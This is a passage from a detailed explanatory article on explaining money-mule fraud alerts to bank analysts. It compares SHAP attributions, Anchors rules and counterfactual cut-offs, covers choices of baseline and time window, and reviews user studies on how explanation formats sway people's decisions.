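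Other problems are practical. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, notes that anchors require the designer to divide continuous inputs into bands, which creates arbitrary limits. If the bands for new payers were 0–5, 6–12 and 13 or more, the "13" in the rule came from the bands, not the model. The institute adds that sometimes no rule can meet a strict precision requirement, and that the sampling takes a lot of computing. *MAnchors* (2025) reduces the computing needed by reusing and adapting rules from earlier cases.

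### Inputs that interact or move together

The three-input model has no interactions in z, so attributions work better on it than on most models. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed a case with interactions. It has three inputs, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed, and the score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃. The system acts on a score of 1 or more. With all three inputs present, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The third input has the largest Shapley value but never affects the decision. Without it the score is 2, which is still enough, and without the other two the score is 0 whether or not the third is present. In a bank, a high-risk destination might work like this if it multiplied the effect of other signs but never determined whether an account crossed the threshold.

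The reverse can also happen. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −½ or 1½, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the output can change only if the first input does, but SHAP gives the first a value of 0 and the second 0.25. This is because SHAP averages each input's effect on the expected output over the orders in which the inputs can be revealed. Revealing the first input raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is revealed first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is revealed second, so its average effect is 0.

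SHAP divides the difference between a model's output and its average output among the input features. The formula does this correctly, but it isn't meant to find what the output depended on, so its result should not be labelled "why this alert was raised".

Inputs that move together cause a different problem, which also affects counterfactuals. Removing the new payers left a score of 0.67, still above the threshold of 0.50, but that calculation kept the inflow at €38,000, as if established payers had sent all of it. Suppose the new payers actually sent €30,000. Without them and their money, the inflow would have been €8,000, and the score would have been 0.17 if the share forwarded had stayed at 92%. The payments from new payers are therefore a trigger, although the number of new payers alone is not. The analyst looks at payments, and so needs to know that these payments were a trigger.

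A bank can test whether particular payments triggered an alert by removing them from the account's transactions, recalculating every input from what remains, and running the model again. Changing the transactions instead of the inputs also avoids most impossible combinations, such as a weekly inflow larger than the monthly one. The explanation should then describe the change that was made, for example "without the payments from new payers, this account would have scored 0.17".

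Searches that change inputs directly can produce stranger results. Wachter and colleagues tested theirs on a model that predicted law students' grades and coded race as 0 or 1. Some of the counterfactuals gave race as 0.3 or −0.3. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. With an unsuitable distance measure, the search also gave one student an earlier grade average of −1.6. For a model of diabetes risk, they kept each input within the range seen in the training data. Without similar limits, the bank's search could return a value such as 6.96 new payers. Wachter and colleagues also acknowledge that their method treats inputs as independent. They defend this partly because it suits people checking their own data for mistakes, where one wrong entry need not affect another, but that defence does not apply to payments.

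When inputs are related, SHAP can fill in missing ones as if they were unrelated to the known inputs, or it can use what the known inputs imply about them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent. For the invented account, the second method would move some credit from the inflow to the new payers, because an account with 16 new payers is likely to have a large inflow. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes how SHAP has split into competing versions over what it means for an input to be absent. An explanation that cites SHAP without naming the version is therefore incomplete.

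### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree outside constructed examples too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy every property on a short list of reasonable ones. In their view, there is usually no correct method to discover, only assumptions to choose and report. Their paper ends with a ten-item checklist for doing so.

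Some of the disagreement comes from choices about how to represent the data that seem routine, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. If the bank recorded the inflow as two inputs, ordinary transfers and instant payments, with half the excess in each, the 2.55 would become two attributions of about 1.28. New payers would move to the top of the list, although no account's score had changed.

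Shortening a rule for display can add to the confusion. *FIPER* (Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loan applicant for whom SHAP ranked the state of the current account and the type of housing highest. The rule displayed beside the SHAP ranking included neither. The rule method's raw output contains conditions on both, so at least part of the mismatch arose when the rule was shortened for the screen.

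Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score, nuSHAP, which replaces the expected output in the Shapley formula with a yes-or-no test of whether a set of inputs guarantees the output. An input scores zero exactly when it belongs to no abductive set, the standard of relevance that *The Explanation Game* (2025) also uses. They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few inputs, and concluded that the rankings were essentially uncorrelated. Their figures are more mixed, with an average overlap of 0.84 on one small dataset and 0.70 on another, but 0.21 or less on six of the 11. SHAP seems most likely to mislead on large, complicated models, which also most need explaining. nuSHAP still produces a ranking, with no cut-off.

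A bank can settle disagreements about cut-offs more easily than disagreements about attributions. If two programs report cut-offs of €26,000 and €19,000 for the same alert, one run of the model at €22,000 will show that one is wrong, but no run could show whether the new payers should be attributed 1.50 or 1.28. This is the best argument for putting the cut-off in the explanation and using attributions only to decide which inputs to test first. LIME may be poorly suited even to that, because its explanations may be too generic. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) applied three attribution methods to a fraud model in live use, and LIME's explanations varied far less from case to case than the others'.

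### Alerts close to the threshold

If the invented account had seven new payers instead of 16, its score would be 0.8006, and an inflow just €50 lower or a tiny change in the share forwarded would prevent the alert. The explanation should then say that the account only just reached the threshold, rather than give a cut-off. "An inflow below €37,950 would not have raised this alert" is accurate, but it makes the €50 difference sound important.

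Such alerts are also the most likely to change when the bank retrains its model. If a new version gives the inflow a weight of 0.28 instead of 0.30, the original account's cut-off moves from about €26,000 to €27,800, which hardly matters to an analyst. But the account with seven new payers no longer triggers an alert. The case record should therefore keep the model version with every cut-off, since nobody could reproduce the figure without it.

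A range is more likely than a single value to stay correct when the model changes. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) describes counterfactual methods that return a lower and an upper bound for each input, so that any case within the bounds would get the other output. The bank could choose its bounds so that the statement holds for both the current and previous models. For the original account, "an inflow below €25,000" would hold for both.

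### Using a model that states its own rule

Most of these difficulties come from adding an explanation to a model that cannot provide one. Lundberg and Lee remark that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and the three-input model is an example. Multiplying everything by ten turns it into a points table: three points for each multiple of the usual inflow, one point for each new payer, and one point for every 5% of the money forwarded within a day. The bank raises an alert at 53.9 points. The invented account has 62.9, so the analyst can see, without SHAP or a search, that nine fewer new payers would leave it exactly at the threshold and ten fewer would clear it.

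Even with a simple formula, one decision can have several explanations. The lending model in the study by Fernández-Loría and colleagues was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the points table, with 12 inputs. One refused loan had six counterfactual explanations and another had 15. SHAP's most important inputs were the same for both loans, yet only one counterfactual explanation applied to both. The explanations also depended on the replacement values. Compared with the average applicant, the first borrower had asked for $16,122 too much. Compared with similar applicants whom the system would approve, the borrower had asked for only $123 too much but earned $32,568 too little, and income became the only explanation. A simple model makes the calculations easy to do and check, but the designer still has to decide what to compare the case with.

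The usual objection to a points table is that it is less accurate than a complex model. Jesus and colleagues say simple models are generally much less accurate, and Zhang and colleagues' argument that mules show up as a combination of moderate oddities suggests the same for OCBC. But neither claim measures how much accuracy a particular bank would lose. A bank can find out by training both kinds of model on the same past cases and counting how many true mules each places among the 100 or so accounts that its analysts can investigate in a week. If the points table finds nearly as many, the complex model is worth keeping only if the extra mules it finds justify the work of explaining it. If the points table finds far fewer, the bank should keep the complex model and calculate the cut-offs by running it.

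## Choosing the baseline and stating the size of the deviation

A cut-off shows the analyst how far the inflow would have to fall for the alert to stop, but not whether €38,000 was unusual for this customer. That depends on the baseline she compares it with. For a used-car dealer who takes in €40,000 most weeks, €38,000 is slightly below normal.

### The customer's past, similar customers or a fixed limit

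Comparing an account with its own past picks up changes in behaviour, but it misses anything the customer has always done and requires an account history. A comparison with similar customers works from the first week, but someone has to decide who counts as similar. The invented account may look extreme among salaried private customers but ordinary among club accounts. A launderer can also influence the choice of group by telling the bank he runs a high-turnover business. A rule threshold is the same for everyone and easy to check, but it ignores what is normal for the customer.

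The three baselines can disagree, as these invented customers show:

| Customer | Own past | Similar customers | Rule threshold of €25,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club treasurer who receives €38,000 every January | Far above a usual week, normal for January | High for a private account, ordinary for a club | Above |
| Student with a three-week-old account who receives €6,000 a week | Too short to use | Far above other students | Below |
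| Mule who has received €20,000 a week for two years | Normal | Far above other salaried customers | Below |

The rule catches only the treasurer, who is innocent. The mule's own past makes him look like a model of steadiness.

When baselines disagree, the explanation should first give the one the model used, because that comparison contributed to the alert. It can then add another, labelled as background, such as "In the same week last year the account received €36,500." The analyst can also use the disagreement to decide what to check. If an account's inflow is far above its own past level but normal for similar customers, the customer may have started a business. If the inflow has always been far above that of similar customers, the analyst should compare it with the income on file.

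The model's baseline may need translating into terms an analyst can use. The OCBC input quoted earlier, "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", appears from its name to divide the last seven days' incoming payments by those of the last 180 days. The ratio would be about 0.28 for the invented account, compared with 0.04 for an account whose inflow never changes. Few analysts could use either figure, but "€38,000 compared with €4,000 in a usual week" expresses the same comparison.

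### How long a period to compare

The size of a deviation also depends on the time window. If the invented account received €4,000 in every other week, the same burst of money looks quite different over longer periods:

| Window | Inflow | Usual inflow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | €38,000 | €4,000 | 9.5 |
| 4 weeks | €50,000 | €16,000 | 3.1 |
| 52 weeks | €242,000 | €208,000 | 1.2 |

A short window suits behaviour that ends quickly, such as a mule account that fills and empties within days, but it produces more false alarms from paydays and annual bills. A long window suits a slow build-up but can hide a brief burst of activity.

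The bank must separately decide how much of the past to use as the baseline. Suppose a launderer raises his weekly inflow by 10% each week. It grows from €4,000 to €38,000 in about 24 weeks, but if the baseline is the median of the previous eight weeks, his inflow is never more than about 1.5 times the baseline. A baseline from a year earlier would reveal the increase. The bank should also leave the current week out of the baseline, or a burst that week will raise the level it is compared with.

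The explanation should give the dates of whatever window it uses. Otherwise, an analyst who opens the alert three days late and looks at "the last seven days" will add up different transactions.

### Median or mean, ratio or rank

Suppose the invented account's previous eight weeks brought in €3,200, €3,600, €3,800, €4,000, €4,000, €4,300, €4,600 and €24,500, the last because the customer sold a car. The median is €4,000 and the mean is €6,500, so the latest inflow is 9.5 times the median but 5.8 times the mean. The median better represents an ordinary week.

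The car has an even larger effect on the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean. €38,000 is about 4 standard deviations above the mean with that week included and about 75 without it. The ratio to the median is 9.5 either way. The usual rules about how rarely a value falls three standard deviations from the mean also assume a bell-shaped distribution, which weekly payments rarely have.

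The median has weaknesses too. It is not affected by events that are rare but regular, such as the club's January trip. If an account receives nothing in most weeks, its median is zero and no ratio can be calculated, so the explanation should instead say that the account is usually inactive.

A percentile, such as "higher than 99.6% of similar customers", works well for skewed data and for comparisons between customers. But it doesn't show how far apart the highest values are, so €38,000 and €380,000 might both be higher than 99.6%. A ratio doesn't show the amounts, so "9.5 times the usual" could describe €190 in an account that usually gets €20. The safest default is to show both the value and the baseline as amounts, since the reader can calculate the ratio from them but not the reverse.

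### When several deviations have a name

The large inflow, the new payers and the quick departure of the money each have many innocent explanations. Together they fit the pattern that analysts call pass-through. The name reminds a trained analyst which innocent customers produce the same pattern (treasurers, people collecting for a group gift), which records distinguish them from mules, and how earlier cases ended. She could work this out from the three numbers, but it would take longer. The name doesn't help a new colleague until someone explains it to him.

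The name can also suggest facts that nobody has checked. Suppose that only 55% of the money had left, over five days, and most of it had gone to the customer's own savings account. A system with a loose definition might still print "pass-through", and the analyst might assume that the money went to strangers within hours. The bank can prevent this by defining the pattern as a list of conditions and showing which ones the account meets:

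> This account meets three of the four conditions for pass-through: its inflow is at least five times the usual, it has at least ten new payers, and it forwarded at least 80% of the inflow within 24 hours. It does not meet the fourth condition, that most recipients' accounts were opened in the last 90 days.

The model that raised the alert may not have used pass-through as a named pattern. If a separate rule or a language model added the name afterwards, the explanation should describe the facts as fitting pass-through, not give pass-through as the reason for the alert.

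### Do people learn more from categories than from numbers?

A named pattern replaces several numbers with a word. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested the related question of whether people understand a system's decisions better from explanations about categories or about quantities.

The researchers recruited 127 people online and showed them an app that judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used two categories, sex and whether the stomach was full or empty, and three quantities: units of alcohol, body weight and time spent drinking. In the first phase, participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. A counterfactual group also read what would have changed the answer, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A causal group read that John was over the limit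 because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. In the second phase, everyone judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations, and for each case the instructions named one feature to consider.

Across both phases, the counterfactual group gave the app's answer in 63.6% of cases, the causal group in 61.4% and the control group in 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. Warren and colleagues report *d* = 0.22 for this difference, where *d* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, but the means and standard deviations they print imply a *d* of nearly 0.6. The gain was 4.6 percentage points, and guessing between "over" and "under" would have matched the app's answer half the time.

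Participants rated the counterfactuals much higher than the causal explanations for satisfaction (*d* = 0.76) and trust (*d* = 0.88), but were not significantly more accurate when using them. This may be because the causal explanations only repeated a number already on the screen. An alert that reads "raised because inflow was €38,000", with no baseline or cut-off, has the same fault.

The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation. Accuracy rose from the first phase to the second on cases about sex (*d* = 0.50) and stomach fullness (*d* = 0.39), but not on those about units, weight or duration. In the second phase, participants were much more accurate on cases about sex than on those about weight or duration (*d* = 0.96 for each).

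The control group also improved on the categories, without any explanations, so Warren and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice rather than the explanations. The experiment shows that people find it harder to learn how a system treats quantities than categories, whether or not anyone explains them. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports two further experiments, with 136 and 211 participants, that also found an advantage for categories and a slight one for counterfactual over causal explanations.

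The number of possible values may explain the result better than whether the values are words or numbers. Sex and stomach fullness had two values each, units had four, weight had 36 and duration had 60. Accuracy in the second phase fell as the number of values rose. Participants did better on units than on weight or duration, although all three are quantities. This suggests that grouping a numeric input into a few bands could help.

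Unlike these participants, fraud analysts work with amounts of money all day. They also have to judge whether the customer is a mule, whereas the participants only had to predict the app's output. The experiment is a reason to try categories on an alert screen, but it is weak evidence that they will improve decisions there.

### Adding a category without losing the number

Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022), in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, turned the finding into a method for rewriting numbers as categories. Their first version split each quantity at its median. In the alcohol data the median weight was 94 kg, so anyone heavier was "high" and everyone else "low". But 100 kg and 115 kg both became "high", so a counterfactual that depended on the difference between them no longer made sense. When every difference in a counterfactual had to remain after the relabelling,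 the method could explain only about 39% of cases on average across seven datasets. When only one had to remain, it could explain about 80%.

Warren, Smyth and Keane's second version labelled a value only as "higher" or "lower" than the one it was compared with. This avoided the problem, but a reader can't tell from "higher" whether the value is high in absolute terms. They suggest adding the original figures for users who need them. They measured how many cases the two versions could explain and how close the counterfactuals were to the real cases, but did not test either version with people.

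A median split would be useless for alerts, since it would label half of all accounts "high". A bank could instead define a few bands in advance, for example "higher than usual" for two to five times the baseline and "far above usual" for more than five times, and print the amounts next to the label:

> Far above usual: €38,000 in the seven days to 14 March, compared with about €4,000 in a usual week.

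Some categories mean more to an analyst than any band. She can check "more in one week than the customer's declared annual income" against the file, and "first payment from this person" doesn't need a band.

The bands lose information about how much inflows differ. Inflows of 4.9 and 5.1 times the usual get different labels although they are nearly the same size, while inflows of 6 and 60 times the usual get the same label. Showing the amounts fixes most of this, provided people can see them without clicking a button. The bank should also record the bands' boundaries so that nobody later mistakes five times the usual for a policy limit or a cut-off.

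### How much a rare deviation proves

A large deviation is rare by definition, and it is tempting to read rarity as guilt. An invented bank shows the difference. It has 100,000 accounts, of which 0.5% are mules. A certain deviation appears in 40% of the mules and 1% of the other accounts:

| | Accounts | Accounts with the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mules | 500 | 200 |
| Others | 99,500 | 995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,195 |

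Of the 1,195 accounts with the deviation, 200 are mules, or about 17%. Although the deviation is 40 times as common among mules as among other customers, the share is this low because innocent accounts far outnumber mule accounts. An analyst who reads "only 1% of ordinary customers do this" could easily conclude that the customer is 99% likely to be a mule.

A rare deviation is evidence that an account belongs to a mule only to the extent that it is more common among mules than among ordinary customers. If it appeared in 1% of both groups, an account that showed it would be no more likely than any other to be a mule. A bank that can't estimate how much more common a deviation is among mules should describe it as unusual rather than suspicious.

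An account can still deserve investigation at 17%, because with the invented costs used earlier, closing an alert was cheaper only below about 5%. The analyst should expect most such investigations to clear the customer.

A second deviation helps only as far as it adds new information. Suppose half of the 200 mules also have many new payers. If only 2% of the 995 innocent accounts do, the two deviations together pick out 100 mules and about 20 innocent accounts, so 83% are mules. But large inflows often come from new payers even when they are innocent. If 20% of the innocent accounts have many new payers, the same 100 mules come with 199 innocent accounts, and only 33% of the total are mules. A named pattern with three or four matching facts can therefore look much stronger than it is if those facts tend to occur together.

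A calibrated score already reflects the deviation. The invented account's score of 0.91 is the probability given all the inputs, including the large inflow, so the inflow's rarity is no reason for the analyst to raise it further. The deviation helps her decide which records to open, and anything she finds there that the model did not have is new evidence.

### False precision and nearly equal cases

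The explanation should give an exact figure for the payments received and a rounded one for the baseline. The €38,000 is a sum of recorded payments, and the analyst should be able to match it to the cent. The €4,000 is an estimate from eight weeks. If choosing different weeks could have put it anywhere between €3,600 and €4,300, the inflow would be between about 9 and 11 times the usual amount, and "9.5 times" would be too precise.

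Cut-offs create a harder problem because they separate cases that are nearly the same. In the previous section's three-input model, the cut-off was about €25,950. Two otherwise identical accounts with inflows of €25,940 and €25,960 would have scores that differ by about 0.0002, yet only the second would raise an alert. The average error in OCBC's scores, given earlier, was more than 80 times as large as that difference. The cut-off therefore determines which customer an analyst investigates, even though the scores provide no evidence that the two customers differ in any way that matters.

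An analyst who reads "an inflow below €19,000 would not have raised this alert" might conclude that €18,000 is safe and €20,000 is suspicious. The explanation can prevent this by adding, "€19,000 is the threshold for this alert, not the point at which an inflow becomes suspicious."

Ranges are another possible remedy. Röber and colleagues asked 236 people online to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. People whose counterfactuals gave ranges of values made smaller errors than people with no explanation, while those who saw single values did not improve significantly. But the difference between ranges and single values was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that ranges are better, although Röber and colleagues claim it does. People who had ranges also left the estimate to the model more often than people without explanations when they could see all the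 details of a house. That was usually sensible in this task because the model tended to be more accurate than they were, but the same habit would do harm when an alert is wrong.

A better-worded explanation cannot help a customer who scores just below the alert threshold, because there is no alert to explain. To find out what the threshold misses, a bank can mix a random sample of cases that scored slightly below it into its analysts' ordinary alerts. If the analysts find almost as many money mules in the sample as among the alerts just above the threshold, the bank knows that it set the threshold to fit its analysts' time and that scoring below it does not clear a customer.

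## Choosing the form of the explanation

A system can present the facts about an alert to an analyst as a rule, a counterfactual, a similar past case, a ranked list or a chart. The choice affects which questions the analyst can answer. The examples below all use the invented account, the three-input model and an alert threshold of 0.80.

A rule answers the question "What is always enough to raise an alert?"

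> Accounts like this always trigger an alert when the weekly inflow is at least eight times the usual amount, at least 13 payers are new, and at least 85% of the money leaves within 24 hours.

A rule that covers a whole group of accounts is useful to a supervisor who wants to know how the model treats that group, but it doesn't show an analyst reviewing one account how close that account came to raising no alert.

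A counterfactual answers "What would have had to be different?"

> With everything else unchanged, an inflow below €25,000 would not have raised this alert.

From this, as described earlier, the analyst can judge how much of the inflow she needs to account for.

Similar past cases answer "How did alerts like this one end?"

> In May, an account with a usual inflow of €4,000 received €35,000 in a week. Fourteen payers were new, and 90% of the money left within 24 hours. The analyst traced the money to newly opened accounts and confirmed that the account was a mule account. In January, another account with the same usual inflow received €36,000. Fifteen payers were new, and 88% of the money left within 24 hours. The analyst found a coach company's invoice and closed the alert.

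The model scores these two accounts almost identically (0.86 and 0.88), so the difference between them lay in information the model didn't have. Past cases are therefore the only one of the five forms that includes evidence from outside the model, and they also show the analyst which record decided the outcome last time. But showing one mule beside one innocent customer suggests an even chance that the current account is a mule, when about 91 in 100 accounts with its score are. The bank should therefore also show how the 50 or so most similar alerts ended.

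A ranked list answers "Which inputs account for the difference between this score and an average customer's?"

> Inflow 2.55, new payers 1.50, share forwarded 1.44.

A developer checking the model may want to know this, but the list doesn't give the analyst a cut-off or show which facts were triggers.

A bar chart of the three attributions serves the same purpose as the list. SHAP's own software offers more elaborate plots that also show how the attributions add up to the output. Collaris, Liang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that this extra information may make the figure more complex. An analyst who doesn't need to check the addition can do without that information.

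She would probably get more from a chart of the account's weekly inflows, which would show when this started: seven weeks near €4,000, one of €24,500 when the customer sold a car, and then €38,000. The bank should not draw the cut-off as a line across all nine weeks, because it applies only to a week that shares this week's other facts. A past week with €30,000 from one established payer would be above the line but would not have raised an alert if most of the money had stayed in the account.

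### Stating the boundary or showing examples

*Evaluating XAI* by van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) comes closest to directly testing telling people where a system's advice changes. In its two experiments, laypeople imagined having diabetes and deciding whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictitious system advised them based on facts such as the temperature, their hours of sleep and any exercise they had planned.

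One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw the boundary. For example, they were told that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 °C, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 °C. Instead of the boundary, a third group saw two past situations, one on each side of it, with the advice that had proved correct in each. Van der Waa and colleagues call the boundary version "rule-based", but it is closer to the sentence about €25,000 than to the rule about eight times the usual inflow.

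The first experiment tested understanding. Its 45 participants, 15 in each group, worked through 18 cases with the system's advice and any explanation their group received. They then saw 30 new cases without advice or explanations. For each one, they predicted the system's advice and picked which of three facts would decide it.

The second experiment tested decisions with a new group of 45 people. This time the system was right in only two thirds of cases. In the 18 practice cases, participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct. In the 30 test cases, they received the advice and any explanation but no feedback.

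| Measure | Boundary stated | Two examples shown |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the decisive fact in a new case | Better than both other groups | No better than no explanation |
| Predicting the advice in a new case | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling that one understands the system | Higher than with no explanation | No significant difference |
| Following the advice, right or wrong | More often than with no explanation | More often than with no explanation |
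| Making the correct decision | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People who had read the boundaries became better at spotting which fact mattered, even though the group without explanations already picked the right fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. But they didn't become better at predicting what the system would advise. Several participants said it was hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a boundary was where it was.

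The results that show no difference call for some caution, because an experiment with 15 people per group can reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation or more. An experiment this small could easily have missed a gain as large as the 4.6 percentage points that Warren and colleagues found for counterfactuals in their alcohol experiment.

The second experiment is more relevant to alerts because the system used some wrong limits. For example, the correct rules called for more insulin above 26 °C, but the system's limit was 31 °C. An explanation that gave 31 °C therefore described the system accurately but was a bad guide to the dose. Participants could do better than the advice only by working out from the feedback that the limit was too high. An analyst is in the same position when she reads an accurate explanation of the cut-off that triggered an alert on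 an innocent customer.

Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people even when the advice is wrong, although they did not analyse separately how often people followed right and wrong advice. Arithmetic supports this conclusion if the number of correct decisions really stayed the same. Following one more piece of right advice adds a correct decision and following one more piece of wrong advice removes one, so the extra agreement must have been split equally between right and wrong advice.

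The persuasive effect of examples was clear (p < .001). The effect of boundaries was borderline (p = .049) and depended on excluding one participant, who had followed the advice only a third of the time. People's ratings of how well they understood the system or could tell when it was right did not correlate with how well they did in either experiment.

The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that stating a boundary helps laypeople learn which fact decides a system's advice. It gives no evidence that they make better decisions. It also doesn't test the explanation proposed for the invented account. The analyst can open records to find out who the 16 payers are, but participants who read "31 °C" had nothing to look up and could only choose whether to believe the advice.

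### Four styles tried on the same loans

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested more forms of explanation on more people. They asked 288 laypeople to accept or reject loan applications, each described by 11 facts about the applicant. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

There were six groups of 48. One had no AI. Another saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy of 83% on test data. The other four saw all of this and one kind of explanation:

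- the three most similar past applications, with the model's prediction for each
- a bar chart of SHAP attributions
- a rule produced by Anchors, with its precision and coverage
- three counterfactuals produced by DiCE, with the changed values highlighted

After eight practice loans with feedback, every participant decided on eight more without feedback. The model was right about five of those eight, which was worse than participants had reason to expect.

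Cau and Spano predicted that attributions would lead to the most accurate decisions, but attributions did not. Counterfactuals came slightly closer to a significant improvement (p = .015, with the threshold set at .01 because of the number of tests), but comparisons between the groups found no differences in accuracy. In the paper's summary, Cau and Spano nevertheless credit counterfactuals with improving accuracy overall. That claim rests on analyses they ran after testing their predictions, and it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

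One of these later analyses separates loans where the model was right from loans where it was wrong. It gives two effects of counterfactuals on the log-odds of a correct decision: +0.87 in general, and −0.84 in combination with a right prediction. Cau and Spano take this to mean that counterfactuals help overall but sometimes confuse people when the model is right. But if the analysis was coded in the usual way, +0.87 is the effect when the model was wrong, and the effect when it was right is the sum of the two figures, only +0.03. Counterfactuals would then have helped people mainly to resist wrong predictions, which is what a bank wants, although this finding would depend on three loans.

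Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions, but this isn't necessarily a reason to avoid them. Cau and Spano cite another experiment in which the explanations people considered easy to understand were also the more misleading ones. The similar past applications appeared on the screen in almost the same format as the counterfactuals, yet had no measurable effect on accuracy, effort or agreement with the model. If the advantage of counterfactuals is real, it therefore probably comes from their content and not their layout.

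The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than the form of explanation. High confidence multiplied the odds that people would agree with the model by about 3.4. When the model confidently recommended approving one loan that should have been refused, 85% of participants agreed. The study used only eight loans, so the applications with confident predictions may also have looked more clear-cut. For a bank that prominently displays a confidence score with each explanation, calibrating the score may matter more than choosing between a rule and a counterfactual.

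Cau and Spano also tested whether different people need different forms of explanation. They measured participants' *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and divided them into high and low groups. The two groups did not differ in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task. Both said the applicant's details mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation, with the prediction, confidence and accuracy last. The experiment gives a bank no reason to show its analysts different screens based on this trait.

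### The same information as highlighting, bars or text

All of this assumes that people read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) started with the same assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* but dropped it after seeing their data. In their online study, participants predicted from students' records which students would drop out of university. Each participant judged 15 students, making a first choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and a final choice afterward.

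The analysis covers 283 laypeople in four groups. One group saw no explanation. The other three saw which facts had counted most towards the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting in the student's record, a bar chart or a written description. In some explanations the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, as a test of attention. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the hidden instruction.

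This doesn't mean participants were careless. Their final choices were correct 72% of the time, compared with 66% for their first choices, and people who decided within two seconds did no worse than those who took longer. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that didn't. They seem to have read explanations mainly when the AI disagreed with them.

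Compared with no explanation, highlighting roughly doubled the time they spent looking, the bar chart tripled it and the text quadrupled it. Much of the difference may be reading time, since the text was the longest.

Participants also switched answers more often with the formats that took longer. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the bar chart multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 4.9, and the text multiplied them by 6.5. Highlighting had no significant effect. For participants with AI experience, the text multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

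Whether those changes of mind were good ones depends on whether the AI was right:

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53% | 59% |

The text persuaded people without experience but barely helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Experienced people who saw the bar chart switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong. These subgroups are small, and Spillner and colleagues describe the differences between them without testing those differences statistically.

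Some of the apparent effect of the format could also come from a change of system between rounds. The group with highlighting took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance and then worked out matching explanations. The bar charts and texts came from a later round that used a trained model and SHAP.

Even so, the experiment should concern banks that, like OCBC, use a language model to turn attributions into prose. Analysts may accept more alerts as true after reading it, and a bank that measures only how often analysts agree with the alerts would mistake this for success. The results also suggest that an analyst who already believes the customer is a mule will skim the rest of the explanation. The explanation should therefore start with the trigger and the record the analyst needs to open, and any fact that could clear the customer should come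 soon after.

### How long a rule should be

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they studied, people preferred longer ones. They were testing part of designers' usual assumption that shorter rules are better, using nearly 3,000 judgments collected online from 390 people.

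The study measured *plausibility*, meaning how likely a user is to accept a rule as an explanation. It distinguishes this from *comprehensibility*, which it defines by how few mistakes people make when they apply the rule to new cases. A long rule can be more plausible but harder to use.

They connect their result with the *conjunction fallacy*, people's tendency to judge a combination of facts more probable than one of those facts alone. The combination can't be more probable, because every case with the combination also has the single fact. The same mistake could affect alerts. Suppose the bank added "and the customer opened the account online" to the rule for the invented account. The model doesn't use this fact, so the longer rule would still be true. It would cover fewer accounts and give the analyst no more information about the alert, but it might well sound more convincing.

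An explanation can also leave out too much. The rule needs all three of its conditions, because an account that met the first two but forwarded no money could score as low as 0.43. Van der Waa and colleagues cite an evaluation in which people relied too much on the system when explanations included too many factors, and too much on themselves when explanations included too few.

A bank can decide how many conditions a rule needs by removing them one at a time, rather than by setting a maximum. If the rule still meets its precision requirement without a condition, that condition is unnecessary.

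### Matching the form to the analyst's work

The participants in the insulin, loan and student experiments were laypeople. Fraud analysts see similar alerts every day, know the usual innocent explanations and can open the customer's file. This might make them harder to persuade, or it might make them skim even more. Jesus and colleagues did test attribution methods on fraud analysts, but the methods all produced lists of inputs, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a counterfactual would have worked better. The icing experiment also tested professionals, in this case pilots, but it compared describing a situation with recommending an action.

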